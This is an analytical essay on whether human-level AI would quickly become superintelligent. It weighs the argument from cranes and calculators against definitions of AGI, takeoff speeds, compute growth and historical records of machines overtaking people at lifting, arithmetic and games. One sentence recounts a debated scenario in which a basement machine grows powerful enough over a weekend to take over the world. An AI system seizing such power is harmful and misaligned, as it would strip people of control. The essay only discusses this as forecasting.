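# Would human-level AI quickly become superintelligent? The argument from cranes, calculators and other tools that exceed human capacity

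## What is claimed, and what the terms mean

Artificial superintelligence is a hypothetical kind of AI that would far exceed people in virtually every sort of mental work, from mathematics to persuasion. Many of the largest AI organisations are pursuing a nearer goal, AI that matches people across the full range of mental work, called human-level AI or artificial general intelligence (AGI). Researchers have argued for decades about what would happen after that. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would leave human intelligence far behind. A simpler argument starts from ordinary tools. Cranes outlift people and calculators outcalculate them, so some researchers infer that nothing will hold machine intelligence at the human level either. People use this comparison to support quite different claims, often in the same words, and how well it supports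 a claim depends on which one is meant.

### Specialised and general systems

A specialised system, such as a crane or a pocket calculator, exceeds people at one task or a narrow group of tasks. The usual examples within AI are DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) systems such as AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Each is far better than any person at its own task but cannot do the other's.

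A general system can do many unrelated tasks and learn new ones. Shane Legg, co-founder of DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist, helped bring the word "general" into use to draw this contrast. In a podcast interview, Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), he says that a former colleague was planning a book about the old dream of thinking machines, at a time when a typical AI program only played poker or only turned text into speech. Legg suggested putting "general" in the name. He had a field of study in mind and had not defined AGI, but people soon began to ask when it would arrive, a question that can't be answered without a definition. Some years later, he and his colleagues learned that the term had already appeared in a 1997 conference paper, which defined it by the sorts of cognitive things people do in industry and elsewhere.

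Some later definitions again include specialised systems. Any AI that can turn $100,000 into a million dollars would meet one of them. Legg objects that many people could not do this, while a trading program that can do nothing else perhaps could.

### Human-level AI

Legg's own scheme divides AGI into levels. The lowest, which he calls minimal AGI, is an artificial agent that can do at least the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do. A lower threshold could let through a system that fails at things we expect of almost anyone, while a much higher one would mean that many people fail a test of general intelligence.

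Legg would check for minimal AGI in two stages. First, the system attempts perhaps thousands of tasks on which typical human performance is known, and a single failure disqualifies it. Then a team with full access to the system's internals has a month or two to find a cognitive task that people can typically do and the system cannot. If they find none, Legg would say that the system is, for practical purposes, a minimal AGI.

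Full AGI, the next level up, covers the whole range of human cognition, including rare feats such as developing a new theory in physics or composing a great symphony. Legg does not assume that achieving the lower level guarantees achieving this one. Engineers might know how to reproduce ordinary thinking but still be unable to reproduce Einstein's.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Legg, sets nearly the same threshold for AGI, the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Because the report requires only "most" tasks, a system could meet its threshold and still fail Legg's stricter test.

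A machine that meets either bar need not resemble a person, because AI systems are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. When Legg gave his interview in December 2025, the best systems handled some 150 languages, but he judged them poor at learning new skills over a long period, as people do in a new job, and unreliable at counting the lines that meet at a point in a diagram. If AGI must have every typical human skill, it arrives only when AI acquires the last of them, and by then the skills it acquired early will be far above human level. Genewein and colleagues therefore expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start, so "human-level" would describe only its weakest skills.

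### Superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly all areas, among them social skills, wisdom and creativity in science. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things that no single person can, they are not intellects and in many fields they do worse than one brain. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

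Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence by comparison with groups of this kind. At a minimum, the system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and it must finish at least about ten times faster. It must do this on virtually any problem that people care about. For a group of twenty thousand experts, the system would have to better the result of 200,000 person-years of skilled work within about a year.

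The test limits the experts to 2010 technology because better tools make people more capable, so a threshold based on human performance would otherwise keep moving. Without that limit, the experts could even spend their ten years building a superintelligence and then have it solve the problem. The report that uses this test also discusses another, under which a system counts as superintelligent once a large group of humans working with it does no better than the system alone. The report describes this bar as higher, possibly much higher, because people might amplify their own abilities with AI for a long time, and it keeps the first test.

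A third scheme, also from philosophy, comes from Chalmers (2010). *The Singularity* uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. These definitions assume that intelligence can be compared between systems, which Chalmers adopts as a simplifying assumption. To make such comparisons, Genewein and colleagues borrow the Legg-Hutter score, a theoretical measure of a system's average performance over all computable tasks, with more weight on simpler ones. They use it to describe AGI and superintelligence as some distance apart on one continuous scale, though they do not apply it literally.

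None of these definitions is entirely satisfactory. Legg says he has tried several times to write a good definition of superintelligence and that every attempt had some significant problem.

### How the definition changes the interval

The time from human-level AI to superintelligence is the difference between two dates, and each date depends on how its term is defined. Legg expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, a news report on the interview. If he is right, someone who counts from minimal AGI would find the transition three to six years longer than someone who watches the same machines but counts from full AGI.

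The finishing date moves as well. Suppose, with dates invented purely for illustration, that minimal AGI comes in 2028 and full AGI in 2032, that an AI outdoes the best individuals in practically every field in 2034, and that one outdoes field-sized groups of experts in 2040. This single history yields four answers:

| Clock starts at | Clock stops when AI outdoes the best individuals (2034) | Clock stops when AI outdoes tens of thousands of experts (2040) |
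|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI (2028) | 6 years | 12 years |
| Full AGI (2032) | 2 years | 8 years |

Smaller differences in wording matter too. Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as separate, so a machine that thinks like an average person but a thousand times faster ranks no higher on his scale than that person. The test in *From AGI to ASI* includes a time limit, so the same machine already meets part of it. Legg raises the possibility that on some tasks, perhaps because of their computational complexity, no machine will ever be much better than people. If so, a definition that requires superiority in *every* domain, read strictly enough, could never be met, however capable machines became elsewhere.

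Legg has had the same problem with forecasts of AGI itself. One person tells him it is three years away and another says twenty, and when he asks, he often finds that they define AGI differently from him. Sometimes he agrees with them about what will happen and disagrees only about what to call AGI.

### Three claims

The question whether human-level AI would quickly become superintelligent contains three claims, which need separate support:

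- (A) Human ability is not a ceiling for machines.
- (B) AI that reaches the human level will go on to superintelligence.
- (C) It will do so quickly.

Claim A is about what is possible. Legg answers "absolutely not" to the question of whether human intelligence is the upper limit, and uses the crane to support his answer. Genewein and colleagues are a little more guarded. They think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least if the intelligence of AI collectives and organisations is counted as well as that of single systems.

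B is a claim about what will happen, so it depends on people or machines continuing the work. Chalmers qualifies his version with the phrase "absent defeaters", by which he means things like a disaster, a lack of inclination, or active prevention. A nuclear war or a decision to stop could make B false without affecting A. He also divides the move from human-level AI to superintelligence into two steps. His "extension premise" takes AI from the level of an average person to beyond the most intelligent person, and his "amplification premise" takes it from there to far beyond. One can accept the extension premise and doubt the amplification premise, for instance if one thinks that the easy gains run out soon after AI surpasses the most intelligent person.

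C is a claim about speed. It implies B, and B presupposes A, but the reverse implications don't hold. Suppose each step above the human level takes ten times as much research effort as the one before. Machines would still pass people, and might eventually reach superintelligence a century later, so A and B would be true and C false. Legg also leaves C open. He is sure there is no ceiling at the human level and thinks AI is headed for superintelligence, but in the same Google DeepMind interview he says society ought to be thinking about whether this will happen "quickly, slowly, never".

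### What "quickly" has meant

The takeoff is the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence, and its speed is measured by how long it takes. The best-known classification of takeoff speeds comes from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading guide to the book, a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Bostrom concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, but that a slow one could not be ruled out.

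Bostrom (2009) had made a weaker claim a few years earlier in *Superintelligence*, an essay with the same title as his later book. He wrote that going from human level to superintelligence would probably be much quicker than reaching human level, which he thought might take a couple of decades or might take centuries. This comparison allows for a slow transition, since thirty years is much quicker than three hundred. The essay also describes one scenario in which the transition takes "weeks, hours", and allows for a more gradual alternative.

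Chalmers defines "soon after" as within decades and applies the phrase separately to each half of the transition. He calls this conservative because he thinks "within years" would not be unreasonable, and he notes that some would say days for the second half. In *When Is "Soon"?*, the economist Robin Hanson compares Chalmers's long horizons with the scenario that Eliezer Yudkowsky had defended against him in an earlier debate, in which an apparently harmless machine in a basement grows powerful enough over a weekend to take over the world.

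A thirty-year takeoff would count as "soon after" for Chalmers and as slow in Bostrom's classification. C therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies a timescale. The timescale also matters outside the argument, because people could pass laws, negotiate treaties and reconsider over decades but not over a weekend.

### Effective compute

Discussions of takeoff speed need some measure of what goes into AI progress, and the usual one is effective compute: computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it. If a better algorithm reaches the same result with a third of the computation, then every existing chip is in effect worth three. Genewein and colleagues build their estimate of its growth from three yearly factors. Computing power per dollar has risen about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. Spending on AI hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year over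 the last decade. And the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance has fallen to about a third each year. Multiplied together,

$$1.5 \times 2.5 \times 3 = 11.25,$$

which they round down to tenfold a year. Ten years at that pace would mean growth by a factor of ten billion. Each factor is uncertain, the last one most of all for present purposes: they also cite an estimate of sixfold a year for algorithms, which would double the product.

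Effective compute is an input to AI development, so a tenfold increase in it need not produce a tenfold increase in intelligence. If each equal step in ability takes ten times as much effective compute as the last, then tenfold growth a year adds one step a year, and progress is steady rather than explosive. If ability rises in proportion to effective compute, it grows exponentially. Genewein and colleagues think no one can say definitively which of these will happen, or whether the truth lies somewhere between.

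If superintelligence needs a thousand times the effective compute of human-level AI, growth at the present rate would close that gap in three years, even without self-improving machines. If it needs ten billion times as much, the same rate would have to hold for a decade, and the growth in spending would probably end before then. Nobody knows which of these figures is closer to the truth.

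## The argument from cranes, calculators and fast cars

In the Google DeepMind interview, Shane Legg briefly compares AI with other machines that exceed human capacity. He points out that people cannot outrun a top-fuel dragster over 100 metres, lift more than a crane or see further than the Hubble telescope, and that some machines fly faster than the fastest bird. He expects machines to surpass people in cognition too. He thinks this has partly happened already, since nobody knows more than Google, and he expects reasoning to follow. He also argues from hardware, noting just before the comparison that a data centre can exceed the brain a millionfold or more in size, power and signalling speed.

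AISafety.info, a website that publishes introductions to AI safety, opens one of its articles with skyscrapers, bulldozers, aeroplanes and bridges, which are larger, stronger, faster and sturdier than people. It then claims that machines can eventually become much more capable than people at general problem-solving, and gives reasons to think that human ability is well below what is possible. One is that evolution cannot plan ahead, and humans are "just the first generally intelligent system that worked". Another is that the size of the human brain is limited because a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, whereas an AI could fill a warehouse.

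Other people argue that it would have been a very odd coincidence if cars had reached the speed of a good sprinter and then never got any faster, because engines and wheels have nothing to do with sprinters. It would seem odd in the same way, they say, if machine intelligence reached the level of a typical person and then stopped improving for good.

### The argument in steps

Written out, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

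1. People have built machines that far exceed the best human at lifting, moving, seeing into the distance, doing arithmetic and storing information.
2. In each of these cases the human limit came from the human body and its evolutionary history. The task itself allowed much more.
3. The limits on human reasoning also come from biology, for instance from the size of the skull and the speed of nerve signals.
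4. So people can probably build machines that far exceed the best human at reasoning too.

This is an induction, so the premises could all be true and the conclusion false. Premise 1 would make a poor induction on its own, because it lists only the contests that machines have won, and they have lost many too. In the same interview, Legg himself says he does not expect robots to be able to do a plumber's job in the short to medium term, even if AI develops quickly.

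Premises 2 and 3 help because they explain why machines have exceeded human capacities. Muscles can exert only so much force, a limit that doesn't apply to cranes. If brains have similar limits, there is reason to expect machines to exceed human intelligence too, and the argument no longer depends on counting past successes.

Premise 2 does not hold for every task, though. One reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten asks what justifies the assumption that there is a superhuman version of everything. A careful child can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine can play it better. The argument works for reasoning only if the problems people care about are more like lifting, where the best human is far below the limit, than like noughts and crosses.

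### What the argument supports

The argument best supports claim A, that human ability is not a ceiling for machines. The tools show that the best ability seen so far can be just the best that evolution happened to produce. Someone who has only met intelligence in people and animals might overlook this and take the cleverest people as the top of the scale. Anyone who thinks machines will stop where people stop therefore needs to give a reason. Genewein and colleagues reach much the same view without comparing AI to tools. They point out that as computers improve, digital systems can run faster, with more memory and in greater numbers, while brains cannot. They suggest that if AI does level off, diminishing returns or hard limits on computing power will determine where.

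Claim B, that AI that reaches human level will go on to become superintelligent, needs more support than this. Legg makes his forecast conditional on progress in understanding how to build intelligent systems. Tools also stop improving for reasons unrelated to human limits. Passenger jets fly far faster than anyone can run, but they cruise at about the same speed as they did in the 1960s, mainly because flying faster costs more than most passengers will pay. Engineers know how to build much faster planes.

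The comparison provides no evidence for claim C, that the transition will be quick. Cranes could have gone from a porter's strength to a hundred times that in ten years or in a thousand, and someone who knows only that cranes outlift people can't tell which happened.

AISafety.info ends the same article by claiming that superintelligence could come "a short time after AI reaches human level", but the examples of skyscrapers and bulldozers at the start don't support that claim. Any support has to come from the article's separate suggestion that AI systems could copy themselves and edit their own code. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten raises the same complaint about a similar set of arguments, saying they establish only that intelligence could increase over time, not that it would explode.

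### How thinking differs from lifting

Each of Legg's physical examples can be measured in a single unit. A crane that lifts twenty tonnes is stronger than one that lifts ten. The argument treats intelligence as the same kind of quantity, but some philosophers deny that it is. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) point out that anyone who wants a single score has to list the types of task, decide how much each one counts, measure performance on all of them and combine the results. They think that different but equally reasonable choices would give a very different answer.

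The choice of weights can decide whether an AI or a person scores higher overall. Suppose an AI scores 90 at mathematics and 30 at reading other people's intentions, and a person scores 50 and 80. With equal weights the person is ahead, 65 to 60. If mathematics counts for two-thirds of the total, the AI is ahead, 70 to 60. Comparing how much a crane and a person can lift requires no such choice. The Legg-Hutter score, the theoretical measure that Genewein and colleagues borrow, sets the weights by a mathematical rule, but no computer can calculate the score exactly.

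The argument can survive this objection if its conclusion is only that, for most mental skills taken one at a time, the best human is well short of the maximum. This conclusion requires no overall scale of intelligence, unlike the claim that machines will have more intelligence than people. But it is also weaker, because a long list of superhuman skills might not add up to a superhuman general intelligence.

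Another difference is that a person decides what a crane lifts, where to and why. A person with a crane can lift as much as the crane can, so the crane outperforms only people without one. Calculators likewise extend what their users can do, but the users still supply the purpose and the plan. Superintelligence in the usual sense would include the planning. The success of cranes is therefore weak evidence that machines can take over planning, since cranes do none of it.

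Cranes also play no part in designing new cranes, though they may hoist the parts. An AI that could do research might contribute ideas to its own successor, and then the history of cranes would be a bad guide to how fast AI would improve. In the same Astral Codex Ten discussion, someone replies to the complaint about explosions that if AI systems improve at a rate proportional to the intelligence applied to them, growth should be exponential for at least some time. Whether they do improve at that rate is a question about AI research that the comparison with tools can't settle, so defending claim C requires a different argument.

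### "Super-equipped" intelligence

Bernard Jennings objects to the word "superintelligence". He argues that the researchers who use it confuse a system that does more with one that thinks in a fundamentally different way. In his view, faster hardware, more computing power and even self-improvement produce only the first kind, so he proposes the term "super-equipped intelligence" for systems with the same cognitive architecture but better resources and faster execution.

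A crane lifts things as people do, but with more force. A calculator is better than anyone at arithmetic, yet nobody calls it a superior intelligence. The objection is that if AI adds only speed and memory to the kinds of thinking people already do, it may likewise outperform people without being a superior intelligence.

The obvious reply is that enough speed, memory and copying may matter just as much in practice. *From AGI to ASI* sets a minimum standard for superintelligence based on results, comparing a system with tens of thousands of experts. For a group of 20,000, the system would have to better ten years of their work in about one year. Suppose that AI never rises above the level of a human expert but runs ten times as fast. Then 20,000 copies would do 200,000 expert-years of work in one year, which matches the experts' total. At a hundred times human speed, 2,000 copies would do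 the same amount. Genewein and colleagues consider a more extreme case, with millions or billions of human-level systems that each run orders of magnitude faster than a person. They find it hard to argue that this would fall short of superintelligence, even though no single system is cleverer than a human.

Such a workforce would have some advantages that no company has. A new copy starts with everything the original has learned, so it needs no training, and copies of the same model can directly share what they learn.

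The sums above rest on assumptions that favor AI. One is that the systems are experts, but Genewein and colleagues define human-level AI by the median person, and 20,000 typical people would not make up a research field. Another is that the work divides neatly into thousands of parts. Human groups also do well partly because their members differ, and Genewein and colleagues say it is an open question how much a group of near-identical AI systems would gain from working together. So the reply works for some problems, but nobody yet knows how many.

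Jennings himself accepts that more computing power changes which outcomes a system can reach. He denies only that it changes the cognitive operations the system uses to reach them. He wants people to prepare for familiar kinds of dysfunction that operate at electronic speed and on the scale of a civilisation. If claim A concerns what machines can do, his objection does not refute it. The objection is stronger if intelligence is measured on a scale like Chalmers's, which does not count a faster thinker as a more intelligent one.

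Jennings also argues that intelligence has a ceiling. He describes intelligence as the capacity to "resolve incoherence under constraint", and holds that there are exactly eight modes of doing this, which arise from three types of constraint and four mechanisms for resolving them. He concludes that, if this framework correctly describes intelligence, a system with all eight modes optimally tuned would have reached the ceiling, and more computing power could not make it more intelligent.

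There are several reasons to doubt that it does, or that it would matter much. Three types and four mechanisms give twelve pairs, so getting to eight requires a further argument for merging or excluding some of them. A different way of dividing constraints would presumably give a different number. If critics can't describe a ninth mode, that is weak evidence that none exists, because a creature that lacked one of the eight would probably struggle to describe it too.

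More importantly, a complete list of modes would not show how far people are from the ceiling. A ten-year-old and a great mathematician presumably use the same eight modes, yet their abilities differ enormously, and the gap between the mathematician and a machine might be just as large. A short list of basic operations also does little to limit what someone can build from them. Computers, for example, can run any program by combining large numbers of a few simple logical operations. Even if Jennings is right about the eight modes, there could be a lot of room above human performance.

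Genewein and colleagues discuss a better version of the worry that AI will add only speed and memory, which they call the "abstraction barrier" and credit to Alexander Lerchner, one of their co-authors. Today's AI systems learn mostly from human writing, so they inherit human concepts and may be unable to form new ones from raw observation. This is another difference from cranes, which aren't trained on examples of people lifting things. It also weakens the argument from coincidence, because it would be no great coincidence if a machine that learns by absorbing human ideas stalled near the limit of those ideas.

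They illustrate the worry by imagining a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the scientific knowledge of the time before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics. That seems right, but it is less damaging than it looks, because no individual person who started from the same books would get there either. It took many people centuries of running experiments and arguing about the results. The fair comparison is with a large group of such models that can also run experiments, and our intuitions about what that group could discover are much less reliable.

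AI has also clearly gone beyond its teachers in at least one case. DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go by learning from games it played against itself. Those games have fixed rules and a definite winner, so a program can easily test whether a new idea is any good, but there is seldom such a test for scientific concepts. Genewein and colleagues leave the question open, and add that even if the barrier keeps each system near the human level, large groups of systems might still go far beyond it.

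### What evolution optimised

Premise 2 explains the success of tools by the limits of the human body. Second Thoughts' August 2025 blog post, *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, gives a more specific explanation. It starts from Moravec's paradox, the observation that the things people find easiest, such as walking or recognising a face, are often the hardest for machines. The standard explanation is that people evolved to be good at those things over a very long time, so engineers find it difficult to build machines that do better. There was no evolutionary pressure to be good at multiplying large numbers or shifting huge piles of earth, so even crude devices like calculators and bulldozers easily outperform people.

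If this is right, the examples in premise 1 are a biased sample. They mostly involve activities that humans were under little selection pressure to do well, and the pattern may not hold for abilities that natural selection did refine. Whether the argument applies to reasoning then depends on whether natural selection refined human reasoning.

AISafety.info stresses that humans were a first attempt at general intelligence, so there is no reason to expect them to be close to the best possible design. But Second Thoughts estimates that the brain's design reflects hundreds of millions of choices that evolution has tested, and considers current AI training methods very crude by comparison.

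Both could be right, since "reasoning" covers abilities with very different evolutionary histories. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that people pick up language easily but find logical reasoning about abstract propositions hard, and that human working memory is very limited. Evolution seems to have done little to prepare people for formal mathematics, and AI has lately done well at it. Genewein and colleagues, for example, mention hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI generated in a single batch, many with proofs that a computer can check.

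Humans still seem to be better than AI at learning from a few examples. Second Thoughts points out that a teenager learns to drive in under 100 hours, whereas Waymo's self-driving cars had logged millions of hours, at least ten thousand times as many, by August 2025 and were still working up to motorways and snow. This ratio somewhat overstates the teenager's advantage, because it leaves out sixteen years of practice at seeing and moving. At sixteen waking hours a day, that practice comes to about 93,000 hours. Counting all of it would lower the ratio for a million hours of driving to about eleven, which still leaves the teenager well ahead. In 2026, Genewein and colleagues still list learning on the job among the clear weaknesses of AI models.

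Long projects are harder to classify. Second Thoughts argues that a month-long project depends heavily on what someone learns along the way, which favours people. But it also questions whether evolution ever optimised people to manage complex projects of that length efficiently. If it didn't, AI might eventually surpass people at this, as it did at chess.

Technology can exceed biological abilities even where evolution has selected strongly for them. Legg's bird illustrates this better than his crane. Natural selection has favoured fast flight in some birds for millions of years, but aircraft fly faster because engineers could use metal, fuel and jet engines, none of which were available to evolution. Aircraft are still much worse than birds at landing on a branch. Similarly, AI may make up for crude learning methods by using more data and computing power than any brain could, and still be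 worse than a child at learning from one example.

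## How long machines took to pass people in single skills

The history of cranes shows how quickly machines passed people at lifting, which we can't learn just from the fact that cranes lift more, because historians can put dates and weights to it. Similar records exist for other skills. The records for lifting and arithmetic are the longest, and those for board games are the most detailed.

### Lifting

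Historians usually date the first crane to 515 BC. The architecture professor Alessandro Pierattini argues that Greek builders were experimenting with forerunners of the crane between 700 and 650 BC, according to Cambridge University Press' *How they did it*. He studied temple stones from Isthmia and Corinth, which weigh roughly 200 to 400 kg each, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Ancient Greeks Used Machines to Lift Stones 150 Years Earlier*.

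With a simple three-pulley crane, one Roman worker could raise about 150 kg, assuming a person can keep up a pull of 50 kg. The worker had to haul in three metres of rope for every metre the load rose, so the crane multiplied force without adding power. The largest Roman type had fifteen pulleys and a wheel that two people walked inside, and it could lift about six tonnes.

Cranes of this kind then fell out of use in western Europe for centuries. They reappear in French records around 1225. A typical medieval harbour crane lifted only two or three tonnes. In the 1870s engineers built "Hercules" cranes that could set 30-ton blocks in breakwaters. A gantry crane at a shipyard in Yantai, China, can lift 20,000 tonnes and holds the record for the heaviest weight lifted by a crane.

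A ship called Pioneering Spirit can lift even more, though it uses sixteen large beams rather than an ordinary crane. In March 2019 it lifted part of an oil platform weighing nearly 26,000 tonnes, then the heaviest lift ever made at sea, according to Equinor's *Record-breaking lift completes the Johan Sverdrup field centre* (2019). Its owner, Allseas, now advertises a capacity of 60,000 tonnes on its page *Pioneering Spirit*. That figure depends on an upgrade from 48,000 tonnes, and the final load test is due between late 2026 and early 2027, according to Beckman's *Pioneering Spirit vessel raising the bar for ultra-heavy topsides single lifts* (2026).

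| Date | Machine | Load (tonnes) | Multiple of a 50 kg pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700–650 BC | Greek forerunners of the crane | 0.2–0.4 | 4–8 |
| About AD 100 | Roman treadwheel crane | 6 | 120 |
| Middle Ages | Harbour crane | 2–3 | 40–60 |
| 1870s | Hercules crane | 30 | 600 |
| 2019 | Pioneering Spirit | 26,000 | 520,000 |

If a load grows from $L_0$ to $L_1$ in $t$ years, the average time it takes to double is

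$$T = \frac{t \ln 2}{\ln (L_1/L_0)}.$$

From the Roman crane to the Hercules crane, the load grew fivefold in about 1,770 years, doubling about every 760 years. From the Hercules crane to Pioneering Spirit, it doubled about every 15 years. Both figures are rough because the table may leave out larger machines. Large teams could also lift far more than any single crane. At Baalbek, in modern Lebanon, Roman builders raised a block of over 100 tonnes, probably by using many winches at once.

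The change of pace is too large for these gaps to explain. It came with steam and hydraulic power, iron and steel, more than two thousand years after cranes first outlifted a person. The rate of progress did not noticeably change when machines passed the human level.

### Calculating

Arithmetic followed a similar pattern over a much shorter time. The economist William Nordhaus measured it in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), using an index on which calculation by hand scores 1. Someone who takes seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them scores about 1.

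The typical machine of the late nineteenth century scored 6.5, and the typical machine of 1900 to 1939 scored 18. These numbers fit a manufacturer's 1909 advertisement, which claimed that a clerk with an adding machine could finish in a minute and a half what took nine minutes by hand. Some people with simpler tools could still beat the machines, though. At a 1946 contest in Tokyo, an abacus champion defeated the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in four of five events.

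Nordhaus finds that computing improved by around 3% a year before the 1940s, doubling every 23 years. That was probably close to the average for the whole economy. His statistical test puts the break in the trend within a few years of 1944, when engineers were moving from mechanical parts to relays and vacuum tubes. The typical machine's score rose from 1,670 in the 1940s to 839 billion in 2000 to 2006, doubling about every two years.

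The cost of a given amount of computation halved about every 22 months between 1945 and 1980, and about every 13 months after that (logarithmic rates of 37% and 64% a year). Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, find that the cost has kept falling rapidly since, though more slowly from the mid-2010s.

Nordhaus warns that his figures from before 1945 are "subject to large errors", and estimates for some early machines differ by a factor of three. These errors hardly matter beside a 500-millionfold improvement since the 1940s. A colleague checked the later figures directly by having an ordinary PC do a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. The PC was about 470 billion times as fast as a person, close to the index's figure of 410 billion for the same machine.

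Machines passed people at arithmetic in the nineteenth century, improved slowly for about fifty more years, and then improved faster because of a new technology. Someone who saw an adding machine in 1909 and knew only that it beat a clerk could not have predicted the faster improvement after 1944. But adding machines and cranes had also been ahead of people for a long time without improving quickly, so passing human level doesn't guarantee that fast improvement will follow.

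### From beginner to champion

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI is likely to develop, has tried to measure how long machines spend within the human range, the span from a beginner to the best human. For each task, it looks for the year when a program first matched a human beginner and the year when one first matched or beat the best people. Cranes and adding machines can't be used to estimate this time because the first ones already outdid a person.

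| Task | Beginner level | Top level | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | About 1956 | 1994 | About 38 |
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | About 49 |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | More than 30 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 (high professional) | About 20 |
| ImageNet pictures | 2012 (untrained person) | 2015 (trained person) | 3 |

Chess has the best scale, because players have Elo ratings, which predict results. A player rated $d$ points above an opponent can expect to take a share

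$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

of the points, so an advantage of 400 means about ten points to every one for the opponent. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a beginner at about 800 and the best human rating ever at 2882. It takes 2006 as the end of the crossing, when a program called Rybka reached 2902. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, had beaten the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but one match doesn't prove a higher rating. With 1997 as the end date, the crossing would take 40 years.

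The start date is less certain. It comes from a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who gives no source for it, and another unsourced graph shows a machine above 1000 in about 1950.

If we accept these figures, chess programs gained about 43 points a year while crossing the human range. From 2006 to 2020, the top program rating rose from 2902 to 3558, or about 47 points a year. Program ratings may not be exactly comparable to human ratings, but they show no sudden acceleration after programs passed people.

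Most of the definitions above set human level at the ability of a typical person rather than a beginner, so only part of the 49 years is relevant to what happens after human level. AI Impacts cites a rating of 1500 for an average player. At 43 points a year, a program would need about 33 years to get from there to Rybka's rating.

The dates for the other games are less certain. For draughts, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) puts beginner level at about 1956, when the computer scientist Arthur Samuel showed his program on television. Part of the evidence, which AI Impacts admits is weak, is that IBM's share price reportedly rose fifteen points after shareholders saw a demonstration. By 1962 the program had beaten a man who later became champion of Connecticut. The crossing ended in 1994, when the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion,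 Marion Tinsley, before he withdrew because of illness. It therefore took at least 32 or 33 years, though calling Chinook "superhuman" is generous, since the draws make it roughly Tinsley's equal.

Katja Grace, who wrote up the chess and draughts studies, also covered Go in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020). She relies on informed guesses for the early years because Go programs seldom entered human tournaments and so had no ratings. She dates the end of the range to 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player. That October, a new version won 89 of 100 games against the one that had beaten him.

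Korzekwa (2020) takes the start date for the video game StarCraft from private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs. His table gives 21 years, though his dates are 20 years apart. It also uses the word "superhuman" for AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that beat one strong professional in 2018. He says the win shows only a high professional level, and that the comparison depends on how fast the program may issue commands. The start date is for the original StarCraft, and the end date is for its sequel.

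ImageNet is the exception in the table. It is a large collection of labelled photographs, and a program gets five guesses at what each one shows. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) tested five people to estimate the level of an untrained person, and their median accuracy was 81%. A program called AlexNet beat that in 2012, with 84.7%. The trained level is 94.9%, the accuracy of the better of two people who had studied many of the categories, and a program beat that in 2015.

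Three years is a very short crossing, but the range is also much narrower than the one for chess. Nobody devotes their life to ImageNet as people do to chess, so the best human performance on it is unknown. The length of a crossing also depends heavily on the choice of thresholds. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project modelled on these studies, treats the same 5.1% as *average* human performance and ends the crossing when a program halves it, so its crossing runs from 2013 to 2017. The project also adds limit Texas Hold 'Em, a form of poker in which programs took 18 years to get from above average to unbeatable.

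People still outperformed models at recognising objects in real-world applications, according to AIhub's *Image recognition accuracy* (2024), even though the models did well on existing tests such as ImageNet.

### Quick finishes and recent tests

Even when machines take a long time to cross the range of human skill, they can cross the last part very quickly. Scott Alexander gives the example of Go in his 2017 Slate Star Codex blog post, *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*. In 1997 the best Go program won a prize for beating an eleven-year-old who had given it an enormous head start. By his account, no program had ever beaten a professional in a fair game as late as September 2015. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, who had won eighteen world titles, by four games to one, and the next year it beat Ke Jie.

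Go programs improved gradually for decades against weaker opponents, but a person who followed only their matches against professionals would have seen no progress in that time and then a complete reversal within months. AlphaGo was still a big leap, and people cared most about this last part of the range of skill. If human-level AI developed in the same way, its final rise past the best experts could be quick even after a long period of gradual improvement.

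AI scores have also risen fast on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. The best AI score was about 5% when the test launched in July 2025. In September 2026 the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%.

These scores come from different sets of problems, the original 50 and, for Astra, a corrected set of 43. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, from June 2026, describes a revision that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Still, the errors can't account for most of the rise. Even if every answer to 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been marked wrong, a perfect solver would have scored 58%.

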